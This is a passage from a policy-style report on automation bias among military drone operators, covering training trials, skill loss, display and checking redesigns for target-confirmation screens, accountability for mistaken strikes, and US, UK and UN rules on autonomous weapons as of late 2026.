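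A trial for drone crews could compare a group that hears a lecture about software errors, a group that practises identifying vehicles without software, and a group that practises with software that sometimes fails. Each group should train for the same number of hours. The final test would need to include both familiar and new errors, and to be repeated some months later to find out whether any benefit lasts. The 2025 experiment at Beijing Jiaotong University tested how people coped with failures during a task, but not whether earlier exposure to failures had prepared them.

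### Whether West Point's teaching worked

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* treats the cadets' lower rate of commission errors as evidence that training works. West Point had made the relationship between humans and machines a special academic theme for 2024–25, and the researchers tested cadets at the end of that year. The cadets also scored nearly twice as high as the public on AI knowledge.

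The timing is consistent with an effect of the teaching, but the study did not test cadets before the theme began or include a group who missed it. Without either comparison, nobody can separate the effect of the teaching from the other differences between the cadets and the public.

Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania was more cautious than the headline, telling Defense One that the result suggests training "could be effective" and that cadets' education is probably not representative of the wider military. West Point could test the effect of training with a simple experiment. It would give new cadets the aircraft task on arrival, randomly assign half of them to take the relevant teaching first, and retest everyone before the other half starts.

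The cadets were cautious but not generally hostile to AI. Nearly 80 per cent called it "exciting", compared with 62 per cent of the public. An army may therefore not need to make operators dislike the software to get them to reject wrong labels.

### Losing skills to the software

Operators can also lose trained skills on the job. Hawley warns that people who supervise automation get less practice at doing the task themselves and are slower to take over when it fails. An FPV pilot who always uses terminal guidance might lose the skill of flying the last stretch by hand, and an analyst might lose the skill of recognising vehicles without a label.

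If operators became worse at recognising vehicles, they would be right less often when they disagreed with the software. In the earlier forest example, the operator classified 80 trucks in 100 correctly and the software 60. When they disagreed, the operator was right 73 per cent of the time. Suppose that after a year of relying on labels, the operator also gets only 60 right. The operator would then be right in only half of their disagreements, assuming the operator's mistakes are still unrelated to the software's. The operator could reasonably rely on the software more than before, but would then get even less practice.

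In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed. Kahn and colleagues report concerns that years of automated flight had weakened pilots' skills. But the crew also faced a confusing rush of warnings, so it is hard to tell how much weakened skills contributed to the crash.

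Drone units could regularly have analysts identify vehicles without automated labels, using recorded video in which instructors know what each vehicle was. Hawley doubts that simulators can prepare people for the most extreme situations, but ordinary recordings should be enough to show whether an analyst's recognition is getting worse. Pilots would need separate practice at taking over from terminal guidance. Jamming may keep Ukrainian pilots in practice with hand-flying for now, but they will need to do it less often as lock-on becomes more reliable.

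### When an update changes the errors

Software updates can make good training out of date. After the 2003 shootings, the Army developed new Patriot software to fix many of the problems. According to an official assessment of the 2006 test, operators needed more training to use the new software than the Army's standard provided.

Civilian companies have made similar mistakes. Boeing added software to the 737 Max that could push the aircraft's nose down, but did not explain it well to pilots. US investigators found that pilots in two fatal crashes and an earlier near-crash did not respond as Boeing had assumed. After regulators investigated its driver-assistance system, Tesla sent two million cars a software update with written notes that drivers could ignore. In both cases, users could believe they still knew how the system worked after its behaviour had changed.

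An update to recognition software might fix its mistakes in forests but introduce new ones in snow. Operators who had learned to distrust it in forests would then reject good advice there, and those who had learned to trust it in the open might accept bad advice when it snows. Matlack and Gill estimate that a drone built today will be vulnerable to new countermeasures within six months. Ukrainian schools expect change, and the academy's founders say they sometimes adjust their courses weekly, but this does not retrain operators who have already left.

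If software is right 95 per cent of the time, an operator needs to see about 100 labels with known answers to see five errors. Few front-line crews could repeat this exercise after every update. Developers could shorten it by running the old and new versions on the same video and sending units the images that the two versions label differently, along with the correct answers. An hour with those images would show operators which errors had changed. Developers would also need to include mistakes that both versions make.

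## Displays and checking procedures that reduce errors

Training covers the errors that instructors know about, and a software update can change those errors. A change to the screen or the checking procedure applies to every decision, including those made by a tired operator. Researchers have proposed several such changes, but most of the evidence for them comes from volunteers in simulations, and some examples come from medicine, civil aviation and cars.

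| Change | Error it should prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show evidence without a recommendation | Commission errors | Less help when the software would have been right |
| Explain the recommendation | Commission errors and algorithm aversion | Screen space and reading time |
| Show confidence or local accuracy | Commission errors and algorithm aversion | Collecting cases with known answers |
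| Record the operator's judgement first | Commission errors | Several seconds per target |
| Require a reason or a specific check | Commission errors; also omission errors if the check covers the surroundings | Several seconds per target |
| Add a reviewer who cannot see the first verdict | Both | A second person's time |
| Adjust prompts to workload | Errors from overload | Measuring workload during a mission |
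| Plant test cases with known answers | Both | Time spent on false cases |

### Showing evidence without a recommendation

Operators cannot follow a wrong label if the software does not label objects. The software could instead enlarge the picture of a covered truck, show its speed and replay its route, then leave the operator to decide whether the truck is military.

Two experiments on simulated military tasks support this approach. In *Status or Recommendation*, Crocoll and Coury (1990) had participants identify aircraft in an air-defence task. An aid gave some participants information about each aircraft, others a recommendation, and others both. When the aid was wrong, those who had received only information lost the least accuracy. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested 18 people on a simulation of choosing and engaging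 targets, using two aids that differed in reliability. The more reliable aid's mistakes reduced accuracy more when it recommended a decision than when it only organised the information. With the less reliable aid, both forms of help reduced accuracy.

Removing the label does not protect an operator from bad information. The outdated record at Minab, which listed a school as a military facility, could mislead planners without recommending anything. Software that zooms in on a truck also cuts out the surrounding area, which may include a family in the next yard.

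Operators who get no recommendation work more slowly, because they lose some of the benefit of reliable automation, which shortened decision times in the 2007 experiment. The delay is reasonable for a crew with one truck to watch and several minutes to watch it. An operator with three live feeds needs the software to point out vehicles, but it could do so with a plain marker that means "vehicle here" and leave the classification to the operator.

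### Explaining the recommendation

Software that recommends a plan can also display its reasons, the predicted result and any uncertainty. Researchers call this transparency. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) tested it on people who played the role of an operator sending several uncrewed vehicles on missions. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered another as second choice. Its recommendation was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

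Each participant completed eight missions with only the plans on display, eight with the software's reasoning added, and eight with both its reasoning and its uncertainty, such as the unknown effect of fog on a vehicle's speed. Bhaskara (2017) reports the results in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. In the table, the figures for plans alone come from subtracting the gains she reports, and the last row weights the other two by the experiment's ratio of five right recommendations to three wrong ones.

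| | Plans only | With reasoning | With reasoning and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right recommendations accepted** | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| **Wrong recommendations rejected** | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| **Correct decisions overall** | 68% | 80% | 86% |

People who saw only the plans did little better than the 63 per cent they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. Adding the reasoning helped with both right and wrong advice, while adding a note on uncertainty helped mainly with wrong advice. This is the most encouraging result for any display change because neither addition lengthened response times or raised workload.

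The benefit of explanations may not carry over to software that identifies vehicles. In the experiment, the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Participants had also received messages that the software had failed to take into account, so an explanation that listed vehicle speed and sensor coverage let them see what was missing. If recognition software mistakes a bread van for a military truck, its display might list the covered bed and the dirt road as reasons. Both features are present, but neither distinguishes a bread van from a military truck, and the operator may find the wrong label more convincing than if no explanation had been given.

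The software was also wrong far more often than armed forces would tolerate. If an aid were right 95 per cent of the time and people accepted and rejected its advice at the best rates in the table, they would decide correctly 89 per cent of the time, less often than if they accepted all its advice. People would probably reject less advice from a better aid, but the experiment cannot show how well explanations work when errors are rare.

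A brief explanation of a recommendation can reduce errors more than a fuller one. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which participants guided a convoy and software recommended changes of route. Adding a reason, such as dense fog in the area, reduced how often participants accepted wrong recommendations. Also adding the time of the report undid most of that gain, apparently because participants did not know how to interpret it. Neither addition changed how often they rejected correct recommendations. Participants trusted the reason-only display slightly less than the others, so a unit that chose the display its operators trusted most would have passed over the one that led to the fewest errors.

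Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and early 2025, from fields including cognitive psychology, human–computer interaction and neuroscience. They conclude that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve their accuracy or reduce automation bias. Spending more effort on verification did reduce complacency about wrong advice. These findings are compatible with the multi-vehicle result, where participants could test the software's reasons against their messages, and with the finding that explanations narrowed Israeli personnel's preference for human sources. They suggest that an explanation should give the operator something to check. "Covered bed, no markings visible on the left side" is more useful than "matches military pattern", because the operator can look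 at the left side.

### Showing confidence and local accuracy

Recognition software can usually attach a confidence score to each label. If the score is well calibrated, labels marked 90 per cent are right nine times in ten, and the operator can reserve careful checks for labels with lower scores. But a score calibrated on the developer's test images may be badly wrong in the field.

Suppose half the objects in the test images were military targets, and the software gives a truck a 90 per cent chance of being one. The picture has then raised the odds from 1:1 to 9:1. In the quiet valley described earlier, where 10 objects in 1,000 are targets, the odds before anyone looks at the picture are 1:99. Multiplying these by nine gives 9:99, or 1:11, so the true chance that the truck is a military target is about 8 per cent, although the screen still shows 90 per cent.

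Engineers could correct the software's score if they knew how common targets were. A simpler display would show its record in similar conditions, such as "right on 60 of the last 100 vehicles checked in this forest". Someone would have to find out what those 100 vehicles were, and with so few checks the true accuracy could still be anywhere from about 50 to 70 per cent. That range is low enough to warn an operator used to 90 per cent on open roads.

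Tests of such displays have given mixed results. The statements of uncertainty in Mercado's experiment raised correct rejections by 14 percentage points. They were also specific, and an operator can learn what to examine from a note about fog but not from a score of 70 per cent. In a related experiment, Stowers and colleagues (*Intelligent Agent Transparency*, 2016) found that people performed better when the interface showed uncertainty but seemed to find it less usable. Bhaskara cites another experiment, by Selkowitz and colleagues, in which showing predicted outcomes improved people's understanding of the situation, but adding uncertainty removed the improvement. When Shaw told students how accurate each of four drones was, their trust changed more than their decisions did.

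Aviation researchers have studied a cruder version called likelihood alerting, in which an amber light might mean a possible conflict with another aircraft and a red light a probable one. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit traffic warnings, concluded that the benefits of likelihood alerting needed more research.

A general warning is easier to add than a local record, but it can do harm. In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, cadets changed about half as many answers when the adviser was described as still in testing, although its advice was as accurate as a well-tested adviser's. A banner that reads "this software makes mistakes" could have the same effect. It gives operators a reason to reject labels without helping them tell which ones are wrong, so they may reject more correct labels as well as more incorrect ones.

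A screen can also show how old its information is. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Andersson and Othman (2026) propose an indicator of how far a drone's picture lags behind the situation of the ground vehicle it is scouting for. This would help a drone crew that receives video from several sources. But the time of the report confused people in the convoy experiment, so the display should probably also state what the delay means, for example that people on foot could have moved 60 metres since the picture was taken.

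### Recording the operator's judgement first

Operators cannot judge a truck independently once they have seen the software's label for it. The software could hide the label until the operator has chosen "military", "civilian" or "can't tell".

The arrangement also shows the operator which cases need more time. In the earlier open-road example, where the operator judges 80 trucks in 100 correctly and the software 90, they disagree on 26. Suppose a first judgement takes 10 seconds and each disagreement gets another minute. The operator then needs about 43 minutes for all 100 trucks, whereas spending a minute on each would take 100 minutes. The operator and the software are both wrong on only two of the 74 trucks on which they agree.

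That calculation depends heavily on the software's and the operator's mistakes being unrelated. In the worst case, the operator is wrong about every truck that the software is wrong about. They then disagree about only 10 trucks and agree about 90, including 10 that both get wrong. The procedure would catch none of the software's errors, and the agreement would make everyone more confident in them.

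In both the aircraft task and the simulated drone strikes, participants answered before seeing the advice. Neither tested the reverse order, so it is unclear how much answering first helped. Answering first is not enough, because participants in the drone task, who had nothing left to look at, abandoned their answers in most disagreements with the advice. A screen that asks for the operator's judgement first should therefore show the video again when the advice differs from the operator's answer, rather than only asking the operator to choose again.

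Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn. An operator who has chosen "civilian" may defend that answer against a correct automated label, which would look like algorithm aversion in the log. The "can't tell" option reduces this risk because operators don't have to commit to an answer they don't believe.

### Requiring a reason or a specific check

The easiest addition to an approval screen is an "Are you sure?" box, but there is little reason to expect it to prevent many errors. If the software is right 95 per cent of the time, a reviewer who clicks "yes" without looking will be right just as often, and will soon stop reading the question. In Skitka's flight simulator, a prompt to verify the automated aid's instructions did not reduce errors.

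Tesla went further in the December 2023 update mentioned earlier, which made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on the steering assistance, and suspended the feature for anyone who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues wrote in 2024 that users could ignore some of the safety features and that it was not yet clear whether the changes worked. The US road safety regulator opened a new investigation in April 2024. Suspension is the most interesting of these measures for a targeting cell, which could withdraw quick approval only from reviewers who repeatedly fail test cases.

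A required check is more promising if the reviewer can answer only by looking at the picture. The answer to "How many people can you see within 30 metres of the truck?" varies from case to case, and the question directs attention to an area the software may not have marked. It could therefore catch omission errors as well as commission errors, which few of the other remedies do. Requiring a typed reason is a weaker check. A careful reviewer will write something useful at first, but after 50 trucks it is quicker to type "looks military", and a menu of reasons makes it even easier to give a stock answer.

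Romeo and Conti found that verification effort reduces complacency, which supports using specific checks. However, their examples of high-stakes work are civilian, such as healthcare and law, where a decision can often wait. Checks also take reviewers' time, and fifteen seconds on each of 1,000 candidates comes to just over four hours.

Opening a second view may delay decisions less than commanders fear. In Andersson and Othman's experiment, 33 people watched video simulations of an uncrewed ground vehicle carrying supplies, with a drone scouting ahead. When the drone's view conflicted with the vehicle's sensors, people were more likely to take manual control, but they did not take significantly longer to decide. Confirmation boxes often fail to prompt people to act in this way. However, the task did not involve targeting, the sample was small enough to hide a modest delay, and people who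 take control more often may not do so at the right moments.

### A second reviewer who cannot see the first verdict

A second reviewer is most useful when their mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. In the earlier calculation, two independent checkers let through 4 wrong labels, while two dependent ones let through 20. To protect that independence, the second reviewer should see the video but not the software's label or the first reviewer's verdict. Some breast-screening programmes similarly have two radiologists read each X-ray separately.

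It is hard to arrange a second review in which the reviewer doesn't know the first reviewer's verdict. If the first reviewer passes on only approved targets, the second knows the verdict before opening the file. To prevent this, the unit would have to mix in some rejected candidates, and the second reviewer would spend time assessing vehicles that nobody intends to strike.

Reviewers who cannot see each other's verdicts can still leave the work to each other, as the separated partners did in the experiment by Cymek and colleagues. In other laboratory studies, the prospect of individual feedback restored effort, so a unit that adopts blind review should score each reviewer separately.

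Two reviewers who are each right about 80 trucks in 100, and make unrelated mistakes, will disagree on 32 of them. Having a third person settle those brings the total to 232 reviews. A targeting cell with hours to prepare a list of buildings to strike has time for this, at least for the targets where a mistake would kill the most people, but an FPV team with a moving truck on the screen does not. If every reviewer watches the same blurred video, a third opinion adds little, so the second reviewer should preferably work from another drone's camera or an older satellite image.

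### Prompts that depend on workload

Software can also be designed to take over some work when the operator is busy, before overload makes them miss things. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (2007) considered this approach for people who direct military robots.

Ranes and colleagues found that Army aviators accepted more prompts when they were busy. They propose prompts that respond to workload, provided that operators can still switch automation on themselves. Both ideas seem sensible for flying. But a busy operator may accept a suggested label as readily as an offer to hold the drone's course, so prompts should offer to take over routine flying or delay the next candidate, not to label the truck.

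Some researchers would also adjust the explanations. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) proposes varying how much a decision aid explains according to estimates of the user's trust and workload. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which concerns ships that largely steer themselves, suggests adapting the detail and timing of explanations to the risk and to signs of the operator's condition, such as slow responses. A ship's operator may have minutes to adjust to a new display. With 20 seconds between lock-on and impact, a drone operator could lose time working out what had changed on the screen. If the system wrongly classed the operator as idle, it would add text when there was little time to read it.

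### Planting test cases

A unit cannot learn from these measures how often its operators accept wrong labels on real missions, where the right answer may never become known. Instructors can estimate this by adding recorded video, in which they know what each vehicle was, to the reviewers' normal work. Some recordings would carry wrong labels, and others would show a vehicle or a person that the software had not marked. In airport security, software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and notifies the screener afterwards.

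Planted cases are mainly used to measure how often reviewers accept wrong labels, but they can also change behaviour. They give people a reason to keep checking good software, and they expose people to failures, which made trainees check more thoroughly in the study by Bahner and colleagues. Measurement is slow because it takes many cases. Even if reviewers accept 10 of 100 planted wrong labels, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 17 per cent. A cell of 20 people who each see five such cases a week would reach 100 in a week, while one person would need 20 weeks.

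Someone could fire at a test case, so units should keep planted cases out of live video that supports troops, and the system should reveal each one before an approval can leave the reviewer's screen. A reviewer could also dismiss a real target as a test. If the quiet valley has ten real targets among 1,000 objects, planting ten more would make half of all the targets there false.

As in training, planted errors make the software look less accurate than it is. If it mislabels 5 vehicles in 100 and instructors add 5 more wrong labels, reviewers see about twice the true error rate. Instructors can correct this impression by regularly publishing the software's accuracy excluding the planted cases.

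### Redesigning a "confirm target" screen

In a hypothetical targeting cell, an analyst sees a still picture of a truck with a red box around it, labelled "military truck, 91%", above two buttons, "confirm" and "reject". The analyst can open the full video and a second drone's view in other windows but doesn't have to. Confirming without hurrying takes about four seconds.

Three of the measures above would change the screen as follows.

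1. **Judgement first.** The analyst sees a short video in which a plain grey marker, with no label or score, points to the truck. They choose "military", "civilian" or "can't tell". Only then does the software's label appear. If the two answers differ, or the analyst could not tell, the second drone's view opens and the analyst looks again.
2. **A specific check.** Before "confirm" becomes available, a wide view of the surroundings appears. The analyst taps each person in it, or chooses "nobody visible" or "view blocked". No answer is selected in advance, and "view blocked" sends the target back for another picture.
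3. **Planted cases.** A small share of the queue is recorded video with known answers. The screen reveals each test immediately after the analyst's decision and shows what they missed.

If the first judgement takes 8 seconds and the wide view takes 15, the new screen adds 23 seconds per target, plus the time spent on disagreements. This fits easily in the earlier example of 1,000 candidates and 20 reviewers with an hour of breaks each, which left 6.4 minutes for checking per look. With 2,000 candidates and two reviewers for each, only six seconds remained, so the redesign would fail, or analysts would tap "nobody visible" without looking, until the commander reduced the number of candidates or added people.

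The unit should log enough to find out whether the new screen works.

| What to log | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Share of wrong labels accepted, on planted cases | Commission errors |
| Share of right labels rejected, on planted cases | Whether the screen has increased algorithm aversion |
| Unmarked people and vehicles that the analyst missed | Omission errors |
| First judgement, software's label and final answer | Who changed whose mind, and whether the change was right |
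| Time for each step, and length of the queue | Whether checks shrink when work piles up |
| Views opened, and for how long | Whether the analyst consulted the evidence |
| Software version and terrain | Where and when the software's errors change |

The record of opened views helps to separate two problems that *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes. In weak automation bias, people follow a system without consulting contrary evidence that is readily available. In strong automation bias, they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. An analyst who accepts a wrong label without opening the second view shows the weak form, and the specific check should help. An analyst who watches a woman unload bread from the truck and still confirms "military" shows the strong form and needs a different remedy, perhaps a conversation about what the unit expects.

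A window can be open on a screen without anyone looking at it. Andersson and Othman used eye-tracking glasses to measure how much people relied on the drone's view, and found that participants' own estimates closely matched the recordings. If analysts can report where they looked as accurately, asking them a short question after a sample of decisions could replace expensive eye-tracking equipment.

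Suppose that 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong. On the old screen, analysts accept 40 per cent of the wrong labels and reject 2 per cent of the right ones. On the new screen, they accept 20 per cent of the wrong labels and reject 4 per cent of the right ones. The new screen therefore prevents 10 wrong approvals but blocks 19 more valid targets. It is an improvement if a wrong strike does more than 1.9 times as much harm as a missed target. Most commanders would probably accept that it does when the target is a truck beside a market, but they might dispute it when the target is a rocket launcher about to fire.

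To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall in wrong acceptances, the unit needs about 80 planted wrong labels on each screen. To have the same chance of detecting the rise in wrong rejections, it needs about 1,140 right labels with known answers on each. The unit would therefore see the fall long before it could measure the rise, so an early lack of evidence for aversion would not show that there is none.

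Analysts should use the old and new screens on randomly chosen shifts, because a unit that simply switched over could credit the new screen for a drop in errors that came from a quieter month. The trial should run for several months, since people may study the wide view carefully in the first week because it is new. If the time they spend on it then falls from 15 seconds to two and they begin to miss the planted pedestrians, they are clicking through the check out of habit and the unit needs a different question.

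## Who answers for the decision, and what the rules require

A log of an analyst's clicks can help a unit choose a better screen, but it can also be used as evidence against the analyst. Operators who expect to answer for their decisions may check the software more carefully. But other people could often have prevented a mistaken strike more easily, so it matters who else has to answer for it.

### Whether accountability makes people check

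In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Students used an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions. The researchers held some students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and others for a different part of the task or for nothing. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias than the others, so the effect of accountability depended on what students had to answer for.

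In Skitka's related experiment with 80 students, 23 per cent of those with an aid followed all six of its wrong instructions, even though they knew the gauges contradicting it were always accurate. The accountability study attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors both to ignoring other information and to believing the aid had better judgement. Having to answer for accuracy gives people a reason to check the gauges, but it may do less for someone who checks them and still believes the aid.

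Results with professional pilots were weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights with automation failures, and making some of them formally accountable made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had also linked the benefit to people's perception that they were accountable. However, careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so this is not good evidence that making pilots feel accountable would make them more careful.

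Drone crews are more like the pilots than the students. They already work under orders and military law, so another warning that they are responsible may change little. Wilkins notes in a university thesis that most research on accountability has concerned dealings between people, not between people and machines.

A unit also has to choose what operators answer for. Punishing wrong strikes but never asking about valid targets that operators rejected gives them a reason to reject everything doubtful, while asking only about missed targets gives them a reason to approve. Asking operators how they checked, whatever the result, avoids both incentives and is closer to what worked with the students.

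In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, which pays particular attention to military systems, Cummings warns that decision-support software may weaken users' sense of moral responsibility. An analyst who presses "confirm" under a label may feel that the software made the decision and that they are only passing it on.

### Five people and one mistaken strike

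Suppose an operator has 30 seconds to review a truck on a forest road. The software labels it military, the operator confirms the label, and a missile kills a delivery driver. At least four people besides the operator contributed to the death.

| Person | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The label and one video; a second view was available | Opened the second view, or refused to confirm |
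| Crew commander | The operator was tired and had confirmed the last 40 labels | Asked what the operator had seen, or replaced them |
| Approving commander | Reviews took 30 seconds because the queue was long | Allowed more time, or sent fewer targets |
| Official who accepted the system | Tests showed 60 per cent accuracy in forests | Barred the labels in forests |
| Developer | The training images included few delivery trucks | Collected more images, or warned the official |

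An individual operator is closest to the strike but can prevent the fewest mistakes. Suppose the software wrongly labels 40 civilian trucks as military in a month, and ten operators catch half of the errors and approve the other 20 targets, two each. An operator who caught every error would prevent two of those approvals. If more time let all the operators catch three quarters of the errors, the approving commander could prevent ten by allowing it. An official with the authority to bar the labels could prevent all 20, although operators working without them would make some mistakes of their own and miss some real targets.

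An operator who had a second view and time to open it should still have to explain why they didn't. The official isn't necessarily guilty, since the tests may have come after the system was in use. But an inquiry that stops at the operator would leave the other nine to make the same mistake.

### Elish's argument and the reply

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human nearest to a complex automated system often absorbs the blame when it fails. She compares this to the way the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that here the system is protected and the person is harmed. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 Air France crash, after which much of the attention fell on operators who had limited control over how the automation behaved.

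The Patriot shootings partly fit her argument. The Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the "ready" order, although other people had, years earlier, designed the system that turned this order into a launch. However, she chose well-known accidents to illustrate the idea, so her cases do not show how often blame is misplaced. After Uruzgan, General McChrystal reprimanded four senior officers, which is hard to describe as blaming only the nearest human.

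Militaries usually reply that commanders already answer for what their subordinates do. Under the law of war, commanders are responsible for any unlawful attack they order. Broadly, they are also responsible if they knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Armed forces can also discipline a commander for negligence when nobody has committed a crime.

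The reply is sound for the approving commander and possibly for the crew commander, but much weaker for the official and the developer, who do not command the operator. Criminal command responsibility also depends on a subordinate's crime, and an operator who honestly mistakes a delivery truck for a military one may not have committed one. Discipline could fill some of the gap, but the organisation would be judging its own procedure. The existing rules make it possible to hold most of these people responsible, but do not ensure that an inquiry tries to identify them.

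### What the rules require of operator arrangements

The law of war applies to every strike, whether or not software is involved. Forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. These duties are binding but don't specify how long a review should take or what a screen should show. Four newer sets of rules are more specific.

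| Rule | Legal force | Who must act | Could anyone check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding inside the Pentagon | Military services, developers' supervisors, commanders | Reviews, designs and training, yes; "appropriate" judgement, only with difficulty |
| Political Declaration on military AI | Not legally binding | States that endorse it | Mostly through what states choose to publish |
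| UN text on autonomous weapons | None yet as a treaty | States, if they adopt an instrument | No inspection system exists |
| UK defence AI rules | Binding inside the Ministry of Defence | Defence organisations and their senior officers | Internal records, yes; outsiders depend on disclosure |

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions, including those on remotely piloted armed aircraft. It requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and the services must train operators in what the system can and cannot do. If a semi-autonomous drone loses its link, it must not select a target that no operator has chosen. This rule does not prohibit a weapon from continuing to home in on a truck the operator chose, even if a bus has pulled up beside the truck since lock-on.

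The 2023 revision added a review flowchart and a working group but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to problems including accountability. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

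The directive's biggest limitation for drone crews is that it governs weapon systems, while much of the software that could mislead them only recommends targets. CSIS argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. That would bring more decision-support software under weapons rules, but could make it harder to identify which part of a very large network needs a review.

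The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, is less specific about design but covers a wider range of military AI. States that endorse it agree that people who use military AI, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. A government could meet this commitment with a one-hour lecture, because the declaration sets no test for trainees and gives nobody the power to inspect the courses.

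British policy since 2022 has required clear human responsibility for AI-enabled systems and an appropriate understanding of their outputs. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive published in 2024, turned such principles into internal procedures and made named senior officers responsible for carrying them out. This makes it easier to find out who accepted a system's risks, but it doesn't give the families of people killed in strikes a right to see the paperwork.

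Staff may also fail to follow internal rules. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts. The principles come from a memo, which has less force than Directive 3000.09, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, the audit shows that outsiders can check whether such rules are followed if they have access to officials.

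### Where the UN text stood at the end of 2026

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) set out a group of government experts' draft elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems. It said that states should take measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It also called for understandable interfaces, training in the systems' limits and a responsible chain of command. Most of these provisions used "should", but states "must" have effective internal ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law.

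The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the report, and that the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch does not list the automation-bias line among the removals, but it may still have been removed. The final report does affirm that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

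In November, members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. At the end of 2026, the UN text therefore imposed no new duties on drone units.

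Even a binding version might not cover most of the crews discussed so far. The final report describes a weapon "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by its operator, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A Reaper crew selects its own target, and so does an FPV pilot who locks on to a truck. But the group's chair explained that the description depends on what a system is capable of doing, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A drone that can choose its own targets would therefore seem to count even when its pilot chooses them.

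### A legal minimum decision time

None of these rules sets a minimum time for approving a strike. A law could do so, for example by requiring at least five minutes of review for each target. This would mainly limit how many targets a given number of reviewers could approve. The 20 reviewers in the earlier example have 8,400 minutes per shift after an hour of breaks each, so they could approve at most 1,680 targets, or 840 if two people had to review each one.

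The best military objection to a mandatory five-minute wait is that some attacks leave less time than that. A Patriot crew may have a minute or less to decide whether to fire at an incoming missile, so the rule would stop it from firing in time. Drone crews seldom defend themselves against missiles, but the troops they support may be under mortar fire and could die during the wait.

Lawmakers could exempt urgent defence, but the exemption would have to depend on what the crew believed at the time. The crews that shot down the Tornado and the Iranian airliner both believed they were under threat, so the exemption would have covered both mistakes. It could still be useful if crews had to record each use of it. If a unit claimed urgent defence for 80 per cent of its strikes, including strikes on empty buildings, an inspector would have reason to doubt the claims.

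A broader objection is that militaries with slow procedures lose wars. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, announcing a new command for autonomous warfare in September 2026, said "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". This is a reason to buy and adapt equipment faster, but a poor reason to hurry a strike on a fixed target such as a warehouse, which can still be struck the next day.

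The more serious weakness of a timer is that a reviewer could wait out five minutes with the second view closed, or run ten timers at once. For fixed targets, limiting approvals per reviewer and requiring a specific check would address the same problem and be harder to evade. For a moving truck, a quick approval may be safer, so a minimum time could do harm. The UN draft took a related approach, calling for limits on the duration and area of an autonomous weapon's operation and on the number of engagements. Nobody appears to have tested any of these limits on drone crews.

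### Mandatory logs

The argument about speed is much weaker against keeping logs, because software can automatically save the video, the label and the time of each click without delaying the operator. But requiring operators to type an explanation before every strike would slow them down, which would be dangerous when troops were under fire.

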